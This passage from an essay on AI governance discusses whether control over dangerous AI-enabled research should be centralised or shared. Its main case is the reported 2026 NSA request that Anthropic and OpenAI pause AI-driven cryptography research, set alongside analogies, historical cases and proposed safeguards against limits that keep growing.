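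Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several. They do not argue that everyone should have the most dangerous capabilities, so their argument is consistent with Bostrom's concern about inventions that any individual could use. They assume that a handful of projects can keep accidents under control, and that a group that has seized power with AI may be impossible to remove. The more likely it is that a few projects can control accidents, and that a seizure of power would be permanent, the stronger the case for several projects. The first assumption depends on how many people or groups control AI. Goldfarb, who argues that AI could spread power more widely, lists easier access to advanced weapons among the risks if it does.

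### The dispute over cryptography research

In late 2026, American companies and the US government had to deal with a real case involving cryptography. Cryptography protects online banking, email and most other private data with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. An AI system that found an easier way to solve one of these problems could expose everyone who uses a code based on it at once. A description of the method can also spread in seconds, and nobody can take it back.

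Some findings are safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

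By then, newspapers were reporting that the government had gone further. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. It wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to the *New York Times* account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer had reportedly told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solution might "melt the internet".

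*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two unnamed sources who said that Google had paused too. They also said the agency was considering security clearances for such research and a right to see any significant findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December, the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). However, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

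The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had replied to calls for restraint on 4 December. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports telling the authorities about dangerous findings and giving them time to respond. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing the research itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she sees no reason to expect mathematical discoveries to stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though many cryptographers without one hold similar views about open testing.)

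Her distinction between finding a weakness and releasing it matters for how many groups should have to approve each decision. A finding that stays secret does no harm and gives defenders a head start, so there is a good case for letting many groups search. One release can harm everybody, so it makes sense to require agreement before anyone publishes. This arrangement is vulnerable to theft, however, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work.

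Whether a pause helps depends largely on how foreign groups would learn of a weakness. Suppose eight groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding a certain weakness this year, and three of them are American companies. Pausing those three lowers the chance that anyone finds it from 57% to 41%, but it removes the groups most likely to warn defenders. If the other five could learn of the weakness only by stealing the knowledge from the American companies, a pause would be far more effective. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others could too, although it isn't clear from their statement whether they found the same ones.

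The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources estimated that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies carry out this work and who sees the results.

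### Common limits on dangerous trials

Because the two kinds of risk differ, control could be divided by type of decision. Suppose the ten cafés share a building and a gas supply. Each manager can put any dish on the menu, since a bad one costs only her own café money. But nobody can alter the gas pipes without an inspector's permission, because one mistake could destroy all ten cafés. This centralises control of gas work and leaves control of everything else decentralised.

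A similar division for AI would leave controllers free to choose their own products, methods and research. A common authority would have the final say only over a short list of trials, such as releasing a way to make a new disease. This would preserve most of the exploration that separate controllers offer. It would also keep several controllers who might resist the authority if it abused its position.

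The inspector's power depends on who defines "gas work". If she can decide that it includes ovens, and then any dish cooked in an oven, she controls the menu. Similarly, an authority that can add any trial to the list has centralised control of everything, even if it seldom uses that power.

Limits also tend to grow without anyone planning it. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposed trials are dangerous, and a screen stops 90% of the dangerous trials and 5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 9 of the 10 dangerous trials and about 500 harmless ones. If the remaining dangerous trial causes a disaster, people will ask why the authority allowed it, but few will ask about the discoveries that the 500 harmless trials might have produced. The authority therefore has more reason to tighten the screen than to loosen it.

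Secrecy makes the growth of government control harder to notice. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approves of the government's work on cryptography. Outsiders can't tell whether such a regime covers only a few grave dangers unless they know which models it has blocked and why.

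The authority may also want the capability it is restricting. According to Faisal, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards. If the companies stopped and the NSA continued, the agency would have something close to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Buterin's chip signatures are designed to prevent this, because they would stop either everyone or no one.

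*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes two earlier cases in which the authority itself was at fault. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would have held the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually gave up the plan. Later, the NSA secretly influenced an official standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards body withdrew the method after documents leaked in 2013 exposed the agency's efforts.

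In the first case, an outsider was free to examine the device and publish what he found. The rules reportedly under consideration could make that harder. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. An authority that can stop people testing its systems is less likely to discover its mistakes, which is a particular problem when everyone relies on those systems.

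Limits can also fail by being too narrow. They don't bind anyone outside the agreement, and they can't cover a danger that nobody has recognised. Bostrom gives the example of an American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, which a common authority had approved. Physicists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the yield was 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

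Several precautions would make a limit less likely to spread or to last too long. The members could publish the criteria for the list, require a vote of all controllers to add to it, and give an independent court the final say on disputes. AI agents could help them check one another's compliance without reading everything each member does. The members could also make every limit expire unless they renew it.

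Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027. Once most organisations have done the same, a published attack on the old codes will do much less damage, and there will be less reason to restrict research into such attacks. It will still do some damage because, as Castro notes, the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, and changing codes later cannot protect what they have already copied.
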